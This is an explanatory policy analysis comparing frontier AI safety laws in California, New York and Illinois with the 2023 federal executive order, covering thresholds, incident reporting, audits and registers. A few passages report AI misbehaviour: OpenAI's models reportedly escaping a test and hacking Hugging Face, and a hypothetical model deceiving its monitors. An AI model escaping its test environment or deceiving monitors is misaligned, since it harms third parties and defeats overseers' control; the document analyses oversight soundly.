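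California's Department of Justice expected to need only eight new staff to enforce the law, at about $2 million a year, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025). That estimate includes reviewing incident reports, a job the final law gives to the Office of Emergency Services.

Two other provisions of SB 53 have little to do with disclosure. One bars cities and counties from adopting their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. The other creates a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research, but only if the state provides funding.

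### What stays out of public view

Developers may redact the documents they publish when necessary to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general request unredacted copies. SB 53 has no such clause, though the attorney general could presumably seek those copies in an investigation.

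Incident reports, summaries of internal-use risk and whistleblower reports from covered employees are exempt from the California Public Records Act, so journalists and researchers cannot obtain them by request. Officials may share incident and whistleblower reports with the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government, but the Office of Emergency Services must restrict internal-use summaries to staff with a specific need to know.

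From 1 January 2027, the office must produce an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must produce one on whistleblower reports. Both will contain only anonymised, aggregated information. Johnson (2025) points out that the public will not learn from the incident report which models were involved. If there are few incidents, officials may have to leave out a lot of detail to keep the companies anonymous.

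### Is disclosure enough?

Safety advocates object that SB 53 makes companies describe their precautions without requiring those precautions to be adequate. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* calls it a "weaker sequel" to SB 1047. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to check whether companies keep their commitments, so enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group also quotes Newsom's own verdict that the bill "does a little, not enough".

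Senator Scott Wiener has described SB 1047 as a liability law and SB 53 as a transparency law, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*. His office argues in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom’s Decision* that SB 53 levels the playing field by turning companies' voluntary commitments into law. Anthropic made a similar argument in its letter of support, warning that without the law, developers of increasingly powerful models might cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. This is a good argument, since the voluntary frameworks had left companies free to make such cuts.

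Supporters also say that legislators need evidence before they can write good safety rules. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue that early rules may entrench bad policy and late ones may leave society exposed, and that disclosure eases this dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. The paper is not a neutral assessment, since Cuéllar is a co-author, but it concedes that California still needs stronger evaluation and fuller information on serious incidents.

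The evidence argument works well for frameworks and transparency reports but much less well for incident reports, because the definition of a reportable incident leaves out most near misses, which are some of the most useful evidence a regulator can get. In 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but the state said the event did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Wiener said Newsom should have accepted the original bill. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

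SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to recommend changes every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only to the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. The department has no instruction to review what counts as a critical safety incident, and only the legislature can change the law. The text therefore only partly supports a Newsom spokesperson's statement to Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". Newsom has since signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent assessments of AI systems, according to Senator Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The framework is voluntary, so it does not replace the audits that legislators removed from SB 53.

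### Is it too much for a state to impose?

Business groups opposed the bill for different reasons. In a letter, the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, called the definition of catastrophic risk vague and said the paperwork would divert startups from useful work. It also feared that published reports would reveal weaknesses to rivals and attackers. Some of the letter dealt with provisions no longer in the bill, such as a threshold of $100 million in computing costs. The complaint about startups is weak because the final text requires very little of companies with less than $500 million in revenue.

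The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations thought a fine of up to $1 million was excessive for a paperwork error and asked for 60 days to correct mistakes. They also considered quarterly summaries unnecessary and warned that a state office holding risk assessments from every leading developer would attract hackers and foreign governments. The concern about hackers is reasonable, and the duty to restrict access to the summaries will help only if the state's security is good.

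These groups also argued that the law should depend on a model's risk, not its developer's size. They cited DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had built a highly capable model with a comparatively small organisation. The governor's experts had also cautioned against thresholds based on company size. The legislature partly conceded the point by acknowledging in its findings that smaller developers may pose catastrophic risks in future and that this may need another law. But extending the duties to small companies would add to the burden these groups were complaining about.

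On cost, the sponsors replied that the bill requires little of large companies beyond what they already do. Anthropic agreed that the requirements would formalise existing practice at several leading developers. The sponsors' reply and the safety advocates' objection cannot both be entirely right. If companies were already doing nearly everything SB 53 requires, complying costs them little, but the bill also adds less to safety than its supporters hope.

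A separate objection is that states should not regulate frontier AI at all. OpenAI told Newsom that developers should have to comply only with federal standards, according to the interview *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers*. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz suggested that some California bills might unconstitutionally burden trade between states. Wiener answered that states had to act because he had no faith in the federal government to pass meaningful safety rules. Anthropic would also have preferred a federal law, but wrote that AI advances "won't wait for consensus in Washington".

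In February 2026, Wiener said that SB 53 would make a good national standard, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). Three months earlier, Americans for Responsible Innovation had argued against adopting it as one, because a national standard without verification would extend the California law's main weakness nationwide.

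## What do the New York and Illinois laws add?

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53. The RAISE Act was closer to the bill Newsom had vetoed than to SB 53, because it would have barred developers from releasing dangerous models. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated a rewrite that follows SB 53 in most respects. Illinois enacted a third law in July 2026, which borrows heavily from the other two and also requires annual audits.

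### How New York rewrote its own law

After New York's legislature passes a bill, the governor can negotiate changes to it, called chapter amendments, with legislative leaders and the bill's sponsor, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Governor Hochul had until the end of 2025 to decide on the RAISE Act. She signed it on 19 December on condition that the legislature pass amendments bringing it closer to California's law, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

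According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul objected in her memorandum of approval that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". The agreement also provided for a new state office to receive companies' reports. Legislators introduced the amendment on 6 January 2026 and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment repealed the December text and replaced it with a new one, effective from 1 January 2027.

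The table compares the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the bill that the legislature first passed, with its replacement, *S. 8828*. Distillation, in the first row, means training a smaller model on a larger one or its outputs.

| | Passed in June 2025 | Signed in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | over 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing costs, or distilled from such a model for over $5 million | over 10^26 operations |
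| Who has the main duties | developers that have spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models | frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Harm the law aims to prevent | 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage | more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| Releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | prohibited | no rule |
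| Theft of model weights | reportable if it shows an increased risk of critical harm | reportable if it results in death or injury |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The most important provision removed was the bar on release. The original bill would have prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the attorney general could have asked a court for an order as well as a fine. The bill also counted a company's own use of a model as deployment, except for training, development and evaluation, so the bar would have covered some models that were never released to the public.

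Hochul's objection had some merit. The bill did not define an "unreasonable" risk or "appropriate" safeguards, and a developer might have learned what those terms meant only when the attorney general sued. But the amendment removed the standard altogether instead of defining the terms.

Two provisions that would have helped outsiders check a developer's work were also removed. One would have required developers to record their safety tests in enough detail for a third party to repeat them. The other would have let the attorney general and the state's homeland security division demand a developer's safety protocol with only the redactions required by federal law.

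The change in the size test is harder to judge. The original bill priced a training run at average cloud rates when training began, so its coverage would have shrunk as computing became cheaper. Suppose a model takes just over 10^26 operations on chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations per second. The run needs

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours.

The model is covered if compute costs $2 per chip-hour, which brings the total to about $139 million, but exempt at $1.40 per chip-hour, for a total of about $97 million. The amended law avoids this problem because its only test of a frontier model is 10^26 operations.

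However, the revenue test spares start-ups most of the duties, as it does in California. A start-up that had spent $300 million training frontier models and earned almost nothing would have been a large developer under the original bill, but it has only the basic duties under the amended law. But the amended law applies those basic duties to every frontier developer, whereas the original bill placed none on developers below its spending threshold.

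### Faster incident reports and fuller frameworks

In New York, developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The original New York bill also set a 72-hour deadline. Under the relevant section of the state's code, *Reporting* (New York State Senate, 2026), the 72 hours begin when a developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has.

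The second trigger stops a company from delaying its report with a long internal investigation. If engineers find logs on Monday morning that give good reason to think a model deceived its monitors in a dangerous way, the report is due on Thursday morning, even if the company doesn't confirm the finding until the following week. The statute doesn't specify which deadline applies when the two triggers occur at different times, but the second would be pointless if a company could always wait for the first.

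New York's fast deadline applies only to reportable incidents, and the amended law narrowed that category considerably by adopting California's definition. The original bill also covered four kinds of incident short of actual harm, if they gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm: a model acting on its own other than at a user's request, the theft or escape of model weights, a critical failure of controls, and unauthorised use of a model.

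California did not consider the 2026 hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models reportable. New York's original definition would probably have covered it, because the models were acting in ways no user had requested, although one could have disputed whether the risk of critical harm had increased. If a similar incident happens in 2027, New York's definition will give officials no stronger grounds for requiring a report than California's.

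New York and California require frontier AI frameworks to cover the same ten subjects, but New York requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one, whereas California requires only a description of how it "approaches" them. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls the two states' requirements identical, but a promise to use outside assessors "where appropriate" might satisfy California's and be harder to defend under New York's. Most companies will presumably publish one framework for the whole country, so New York's wording may affect what people read in other states too.

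New York also has more control than California over how often developers submit confidential summaries of risk from internal use. California lets a developer choose its own reasonable schedule, but New York must agree to any departure from quarterly summaries. Davis Wright Tremaine advises clients to consider asking for less frequent summaries, so New York officials will probably get such requests early.

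In one respect New York's law is plainly weaker than California's. It has no whistleblower protections, as Morrison Foerster points out.

### The New York office and its register

California sends developers' reports to its disaster response agency. New York created the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) to receive its reports. DIGIT is part of the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers and has enforced cybersecurity rules for nearly a decade.

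DIGIT has broad power to make rules, which California's agency lacks. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026) says DIGIT may consider additional requirements to report or publish information, including what developers must supply after an incident and whether they must send their frameworks to the state. This could let New York restore some of what the rewrite removed. DIGIT might, for example, require reports of near misses, although developers would surely argue that an agency cannot widen a definition that legislators chose to narrow.

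In September 2026, Hochul suggested that the state could go further and require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch" (Spangler 2026, *NY' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Requiring a kill switch would probably need a new law, because DIGIT's power to add requirements covers reporting and publication, and its general power is to implement the statute, which does not regulate how developers build their models.

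The same announcement introduced the office's first full-time employee, a little over three months before the law was due to take effect. The law divides the office's running costs among large developers.

Large frontier developers must also register. From 1 January 2027, they must file a disclosure statement and pay their share of the costs before they can develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. DIGIT opened the registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Unlike a licensing regulator, DIGIT has no grounds under the statute for turning away a company that files and pays.

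The statement must give the company's names, its main address and New York offices, three contacts, and certain owners (New York State Senate, *Large frontier developer disclosure*, 2026). A privately held company must list everyone who owns at least 5 per cent of it, or did in the previous five years. A publicly traded company need only list owners of 50 per cent or more, and many have no such owner. Federal securities law already makes most investors disclose stakes above 5 per cent in public companies, which narrows the difference. The register covers who owns the company, but not who holds copies of a model's weights.

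Companies must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if a frontier model changes hands or the information changes materially. DIGIT can also require other information, which may be more useful than the fixed list. The office must publish the names of the companies that have filed, so the public will have an official list of large frontier developers, which California's law does not provide.

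DIGIT can fine a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1 per cent of revenue for the smallest company that has to register. The attorney general can seek larger penalties from large developers for failing to publish or send a required document, making misleading statements, not reporting an incident, or breaking their own frameworks. The New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026) caps these penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. California's limit stays at $1 million for repeat violations.

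EconoTimes reported that on 17 November 2026 Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws, and was still hiring for it. New York will therefore have one specialised team to receive the reports and another to bring cases. DIGIT may pass incident reports and internal-use summaries to the attorney general or other government bodies.

That discretion might extend New York's influence to other states. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes using an existing platform for financial regulators as a secure channel for states to share the confidential reports. Officials elsewhere would get information that their own legislatures have not required, but each additional recipient would add to the risk of leaks.

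### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) passed the state Senate 52 to 5 on 21 May 2026 and the House 110 to 0 six days later, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. The Daily Herald reported that he said "Congress and the president ought to be passing similar legislation" and accused many of them of serving special interests.

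Illinois uses the same definitions of frontier model, large frontier developer, catastrophic risk and critical safety incident as California, with trivial differences. It adds an annual audit, which California's legislators cut from SB 53, to check whether companies do what they say. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028 or from 90 days after they first qualify as large, whichever is later.

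The auditor must be competent to do the audit and have experience employing or contracting with people who understand frontier model safety. An accounting firm that brings in AI specialists could therefore qualify, as could a specialist evaluator that knows how to run an audit. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but the payment cannot depend on the audit's result.

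Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" but does not license them or keep an approved list. These standards are well established for company accounts but much less so for AI safety, so the first auditors will have to work out for themselves how much testing and inspection is enough.

Auditors will check compliance with section 10 of the Act, which sets the duties on frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and misleading statements. Because the section also requires a developer to follow its framework, auditors must check whether the company ran the tests and applied the safeguards it promised. The audit does not cover incident reporting, whistleblower protection or registration, which are in other sections.

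The auditor also does not have to decide whether a model is safe. A company with a vague framework will pass more easily than one with precise commitments, which adds to the incentive to promise little. Still, the audit provides the systematic check on companies' commitments that Americans for Responsible Innovation found missing from SB 53.

The developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of its published documents. It may insist that the auditor read sensitive material on its premises, limit note-taking and copying, and require confidentiality. These precautions make sense for information that could help someone steal a model, but they could make it hard for an auditor to support an unwelcome finding with evidence.

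The auditor's report must state whether the company has substantially complied, describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, and recommend improvements. It must also assess internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority. The auditor must explain its methods, name the people who worked on the audit and disclose any conflicts of interest they have. The lead auditor must sign the report.

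Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy on its website. It may redact on the same grounds as in California. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive a redacted copy, and the developer may still redact the report if they ask for access. Another clause exempts unredacted reports that officials hold from public records requests, so legislators evidently expected officials to obtain some, perhaps during an investigation.

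A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for later violations. Failing an audit is not itself an offence, but a frank report might supply evidence of a violation. An auditor who wants to be hired again next year therefore has a reason to describe a serious failure as a minor one. The ban on payment by results doesn't remove that pressure. A longer fixed term, or a state body that assigned auditors to companies, would have reduced it.

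Illinois's duty to publish and follow a framework begins on 1 January 2028, the same day as its audit duty. The Act sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so the public may not see the first audit reports until well into 2028 or later.

### Other differences in Illinois

Some of the Act starts earlier. From 1 January 2027, frontier developers must publish transparency reports for new models and report critical safety incidents to the emergency management agency and the attorney general. Incident reports are due within 72 hours of the developer learning enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, which is also the second trigger in New York's law. Large developers must provide the risk summaries in their transparency reports in machine-readable form, which should make it easier for researchers to compare models.

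Illinois also copied New York's register, including its ownership thresholds and the fine of $1,000 a day, but requires companies to renew their statements every year. Its whistleblower protections come from California and cover the same narrow group of employees, but they also protect reports made directly to the emergency management agency. Other employees can still report violations under the state's general whistleblower law.

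A clause meant to keep whistleblower reports out of public records cites the wrong section of the Act. It refers to reports made under section 30, but the whistleblower provisions are in section 20. A court would probably read the clause as legislators intended, but an employee deciding whether to come forward might not want to rely on that.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) also lists a ban on local AI regulation as one of the Act's distinctive features. The ban covers all local regulation of frontier models, whereas SB 53's covers only local regulation of catastrophic risk.

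### A patchwork or a common standard?

Illinois was the third state to impose such duties on large AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a briefing by the law firm Skadden (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Most state legislatures finish their regular sessions by early summer, so a fourth law before the end of 2026 would have been unusual.

The briefing calls the three laws part of an "emerging patchwork", which is also the technology industry's usual complaint about state regulation. A company that operates nationally has to follow every state's rules, and each new law adds more forms, deadlines and officials. Wiley's lawyers similarly said that New York had created "another unique state standard" while the Trump administration was trying to replace state laws with a federal one.

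MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the three laws' definitions, requirements and enforcement as nearly identical. It also notes that OpenAI has endorsed the laws as the foundation for a de facto national standard, an approach the company calls "reverse federalism". In 2025, by contrast, OpenAI wanted only federal standards to apply.

So far, a developer can use most of the same work to comply with all three states' laws. It can write one framework in enough detail for New York and publish it for all three. If it has a critical safety incident, it can prepare one report within 72 hours and send it to New York, Illinois and California, since all three require the same basic facts. The extra work is mainly two registrations and one audit a year, which is little for a company with over $500 million in revenue.

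The overlap also makes the Illinois audit more valuable. If a company uses the same framework everywhere and an auditor finds that it has broken that framework, the attorneys general of California and New York can read the published report and consider bringing their own cases.

The complaint could become stronger with time, because DIGIT can add reporting requirements without going back to the legislature and any of the three states can amend its law. Illinois has made some provision for a single national standard. A developer may be able to comply with an equivalent federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of the entire Illinois Act, but only if the federal standard also requires independent audits. New York offers this option only for incident reports.

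## Which of the order's duties reappear in state law?

California, New York and Illinois all use the 2023 order's threshold of 10^26 operations to decide which models their laws cover, but they kept much less of what the order made companies report. None of the three requires companies to tell officials that they are training a large model or to report computing clusters.

### The order, element by element

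The table compares section 4.2 of the order, as printed in the Federal Register, with three state statutes: the California law, as copied in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025); the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended; and the Act published by the Illinois General Assembly. "Changed" means the state law covers the subject but requires different information or a different recipient.

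| Element of the 2023 order | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 10^26 operations | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped |
| Notice of planned and ongoing training | Dropped | Dropped: the register lists developers, not training runs | Dropped: as in New York |
| Ownership and possession of weights | Dropped | Changed: register of the company's main owners | Changed: as in New York |
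| Security of weights | Changed: public description in the framework | Changed: public description "in detail" | Changed: as in California, from 2028 |
| Red-team results | Changed: public summary of risk assessments at release | Changed: as in California | Changed: as in California, but machine-readable |
| Large computing clusters | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped |
| Foreign customers' training runs | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped |
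| Federal government as recipient | Changed: the state receives reports and may forward those on incidents and from whistleblowers | Changed: the state may forward incident reports and internal-use summaries | Changed: the state may forward incident reports |

The threshold of 10^26 operations is the only element that all three states kept, but the models it covers have changed. No model on the market in 2023 reached it. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that training took 2.1 × 10^25 operations for GPT-4 and 5 × 10^25 for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, announced that December. Its list, which runs to about mid-2025, puts two models above the threshold. They are xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and, more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26. The number is almost certainly higher in December 2026, because the leading developers have released several generations of models since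 the list ends. But companies seldom disclose training compute, and the state laws don't require them to, so outsiders have to estimate it. Epoch AI's estimates from benchmark scores are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so GPT-4.5, at an estimated 6.4 × 10^25, could be on either side of the threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts that 103 to 306 models will have passed the lower mark of 10^25 by the end of 2028, compared with 33 on Epoch AI's list.

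The state laws have no equivalent of the order's lower threshold for biological models. All three define a foundation model as one trained on a broad data set and designed for general output, so a specialised model trained on DNA or proteins would probably fall outside the definition even if it took more than 10^26 operations to train. The order's interim rule covered "any model" trained primarily on biological sequences with a thousandth of that computing power. Newsom complained that SB 1047 ignored smaller, specialised models, a gap that the order addressed at least for biology but that the law he signed a year later leaves open.

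Nothing in state law replaces the cluster reports. SB 1047 came closest, because it put duties on companies that supply computing power as well as on developers, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Losing the foreign-customer reports changes less in practice, since Commerce never finished the rule that would have required them.

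The order required companies to report the physical and digital protections for their model weights and, separately, how they protected the training process. The state laws require a description of "cybersecurity practices" for unreleased weights. A developer could cover that subject without mentioning guards, locks or the integrity of its training data. The description is also public, so a sensible company will keep it general, since details useful to an inspector would also be useful to someone trying to steal the weights.

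The federal government can still receive some of the information states collect, but only if state officials choose to send it. If developers reported incidents under an equivalent federal rule instead of a state's, New York would still require them to send it copies at the same time as they file with federal officials, while California would not require copies.

### Later, more public and less detailed

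The order required companies to report while they were planning and training a model, but the main document that state law requires, the transparency report, is due only at release. A company can therefore train, test and privately use a model for months before it has to give anyone outside a document about it. The exception is the regular summary of risks from internal use that large developers send to the state.

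According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, SB 53 left out the pre-training duties that SB 1047 would have imposed and concentrates on deployment. A missing report is obvious when the duty is tied to release, because everyone can see a release, whereas outsiders would have had little chance of noticing an undeclared training run. But a report at release comes too late to help officials who might want to raise a concern before the developer releases the model.

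The second large change is who gets to read the information. The Federal Register (2024) notice explains that answers to Commerce would have been confidential under section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which bars publication unless the president decides that secrecy would be contrary to the national defence. The state laws require developers to publish their frameworks and transparency reports on their websites, where anyone can read them, including rival companies and Commerce.

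However, a responsible developer will not publish the details of how its model could help someone make a pathogen, and the state laws allow it to redact them to protect public safety. Under the order, officials could have received those details in confidence. The state laws don't require companies to send officials unredacted transparency reports, so the fullest account of a dangerous test may now stay inside the company. Illinois's auditors will be able to see that account from 2028, but under confidentiality rules that the developer sets.

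The third change is in how developers report test results. Under the order, companies were to report the results of red-team tests, and Commerce planned to send follow-up questions and allow seven days for clarifications. Under the state laws, a large developer summarises the assessments it made under its own framework, and their results. The developer therefore decides what outsiders learn, both when it chooses which assessments to promise in its framework and when it writes the summary.

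If a company ran 20 biological tests and the model did alarmingly well on two of them, Commerce could have asked for all 20 results under the order. A summary for California might accurately conclude that the overall risk was acceptable once the company had added safeguards, without describing either alarming result. California prohibits materially misleading summaries, but a short summary can leave out a lot without being misleading.

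An earlier version of SB 53 included amendments, described by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, that would have required developers to disclose when a model exceeded one of their capability thresholds and to document their response. The final law does not expressly require either, though an honest summary of results would normally reveal that a model had exceeded a threshold.

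The state laws also cover a narrower range of subjects. The order's interim test areas included hacking abilities regardless of who directed the work, but the states' definition of catastrophic risk leaves out cyberattacks that humans closely direct. A developer could therefore argue that the summary need not include results from tests of how much a model helps human hackers, which are among the more useful tests a company can run.

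### What the states added

The states also created duties and protections that section 4.2 did not contain:

- Published frameworks. Large developers must follow their own plans, whereas the order only asked what companies had done.
- Incident reports. Commerce would have heard about critical safety incidents only through its regular questions.
- Whistleblower protection, in California and Illinois only.
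- Size tests. Most state duties apply only to large developers, whereas the order applied to any company that met its technical conditions.
- Audits, so far in Illinois only. According to CSIS, a Michigan bill would also require outside audits but is not close to passing.
- Fines. The order set no fines of its own and relied on the Defense Production Act for enforcement.

The size test differs from the others because it excludes some companies, so a state may require very little information about a model that would have greatly interested Commerce.

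### One model under each regime

A hypothetical company with $2 billion in annual revenue trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. Training starts on 1 March 2028, in the first year when all of Illinois's duties apply. On 10 June, tests on the finished model show that it gives novices real help with biological weapons. On 20 July, thieves copy the weights, but nobody is hurt. Staff begin using the model on 1 August, and the company releases it on 15 October.

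For the federal column, we assume that the order was still in force, Commerce had finalised its 2024 rule as proposed, and Commerce sent questions a week after each quarterly notice. For the states, we assume that the company already has a framework, does some of its work on the model in each state, and sends its internal-use summaries at the end of each quarter.

| Event | 2023 order with the 2024 rule | California | New York | Illinois |
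|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training starts, 1 March | Commerce knows by 15 October 2027 | No report | No report on the run | No report on the run |
| Biological finding, 10 June | Commerce, by 21 August | The public, in summary, by 15 October | As in California | As in California |
| Theft of weights, 20 July | Commerce, probably by 21 August | No report | No report | No report |
| Internal use, 1 August | No specific report | Emergency office, around 30 September, if the company assessed the risk | DIGIT, on the same terms | Emergency agency, on the same terms |
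| Release, 15 October | No specific report | The public, the same day | The public, the same day | The public, the same day; an auditor later |

Under the order, Commerce would have known about a run scheduled for March more than four months before it began, because the notice due on 15 October covered everything planned until 15 April. If the company had decided on the run later, it would have appeared in the January notice instead. New York and Illinois would have the company on their registers, but registration would not require it to disclose what it is training.

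Under the federal rule, Commerce would have received the biological finding by 21 August, 72 days after the test. The company's next notice was due on 15 July, Commerce's questions would arrive on 22 July, and the answers would be due 30 days later. The proposed timetable had no faster route for an urgent result. Still, Commerce would have had the finding 55 days before release, in whatever detail it asked for. The public summary that the states require would come 127 days after the test, when customers could already use the model.

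State officials might learn something sooner from the internal-use summary, but only if the company had assessed biological misuse as a risk of its own staff using the model. The company might reasonably treat it as a risk of public release instead and leave it out of the summary. New York might not get a summary at all if the company kept the work outside the state, because the Act covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York.

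The order and the state laws differ most in how they treat the theft. The order required each company to report who possessed the weights and how the company was protecting them, though it did not specifically require reports of theft. A company could hardly answer those questions honestly in August without mentioning that criminals had a copy. Under the states' injury test, the company would have to report the theft only if someone later used the stolen model to do serious harm, when the warning would be much less useful.

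New York's original bill would have required a report in this case, because the theft of a model with a known biological danger surely shows an increased risk of critical harm. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also requires companies to report thefts that injure no one. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, to the European AI Office. This duty may be harder to apply to a model that the company has not yet released in Europe. If it does apply, an American signatory would have to report the theft to the European AI Office but not to any US state.

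The theft could also come out less directly. A member of the safety team in California or Illinois could report it to the state attorney general and would have legal protection, since a stolen model with this ability is a clear danger to public health. The October transparency report need not mention the theft, but a claim that the company's security is excellent might then count as a misleading statement. An Illinois auditor checking whether the company had followed the security section of its framework could also discover the theft, and a redacted account might then appear on the company's website in 2029.

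Internal use is the only stage at which the states would learn more than Commerce did under the order. The order covered training, developing and producing a model, but it did not specifically require a company to report that it was using a finished one. By 2028 this omission could be serious, since a developer's own staff may use its most capable model for months before anyone else does.

The result also depends heavily on the company's revenue. If it earned $200 million instead of $2 billion, the federal column would stay the same, but the states would require only the basic transparency report, and the company would not have to include the biological finding in any document.

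In one respect, this comparison makes the federal system look better than it was, because the 2024 rule never took effect and the January 2024 survey collected information only once.

### Did the state laws descend from the order?

The compute threshold is the best evidence that the state laws draw on the order. CSIS finds that state bills often use a high compute threshold "inspired by" the 2023 order, and the wording supports this. The order set its threshold as "a quantity of computing power" and counted it in "integer or floating-point operations". Both phrases appear in all three state laws. Drafters working independently could have chosen the same round number, but they would be unlikely to choose the same wording. SB 53 may have drawn on the order indirectly through SB 1047, which used the number earlier.

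The risks in the state laws resemble those in the order more loosely. The states' definition of catastrophic risk has much the same three parts as the order's list of dangerous abilities, with some ordinary crimes added. This is weaker evidence that the states borrowed from the order, because Anthropic had published a framework covering some of these dangers a month before Biden signed the order. The companies and the White House were also discussing the same risks in 2023, so each could have influenced the other.

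California's lawmakers attributed SB 53's duties to sources other than the order. In the findings at the start of the bill, they credit the governor's expert group and its report, and describe published frameworks as something the major developers had "already voluntarily established". The findings don't mention the order, and neither does the background section of the floor analysis by the Office of Senate Floor Analyses, which begins with SB 1047 and Newsom's veto. The Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, writes in the same analysis that the expert report "forms the foundation for SB 53". It matches four parts of the bill to the report's recommendations: published protocols, results of pre-release assessments, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. It also traces some of the required contents to the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford project that scores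 developers on how much they disclose.

The silence about the order doesn't prove that nobody had it in mind, because the bill's sponsors had political reasons to cite something else. By September 2025, Trump had revoked the order and his administration was attacking AI regulation, so a comparison with Biden's policy would have won few extra votes. A report commissioned by the governor who had to sign the bill was much more useful to cite. But the law's contents, like its citations, suggest that the drafters didn't start from section 4.2. If they had, one would expect to find some trace of the training notices or cluster reports, which were that section's most distinctive features.

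SB 53's framework, capability thresholds and report at release come from what companies were already doing. CSIS concludes that the strictest state proposals failed while "more modest approaches that mirror industrial practice have become law". Its comparison includes a transparency proposal that Anthropic wrote to inform legislators. That proposal had no security measures for model weights, so the states must have taken those from somewhere else. They may have come from the order, but the commitments that companies made in Seoul in 2024 also covered security, as did most of the companies' frameworks.

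Much of the rest of SB 53 came from SB 1047, including whistleblower protections, the plan for a public computing cluster and the aim of sparing small companies. In its analysis of SB 1047, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection defended the bill as "not onerous" partly because it covered only models that cost over $100 million to train. SB 53 replaced that cost test with a revenue test that had a similar purpose.

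Some of the provisions that California dropped after SB 1047 later appeared in other states. The Future of Privacy Forum lists annual independent audits and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents among the parts of SB 1047 that SB 53 left out. New York and Illinois now have the 72-hour deadline, and Illinois also requires the audits. The main exception is the shutdown requirement, which CSIS did not find in any of the newer bills it compared from California, Illinois, Michigan and New York.

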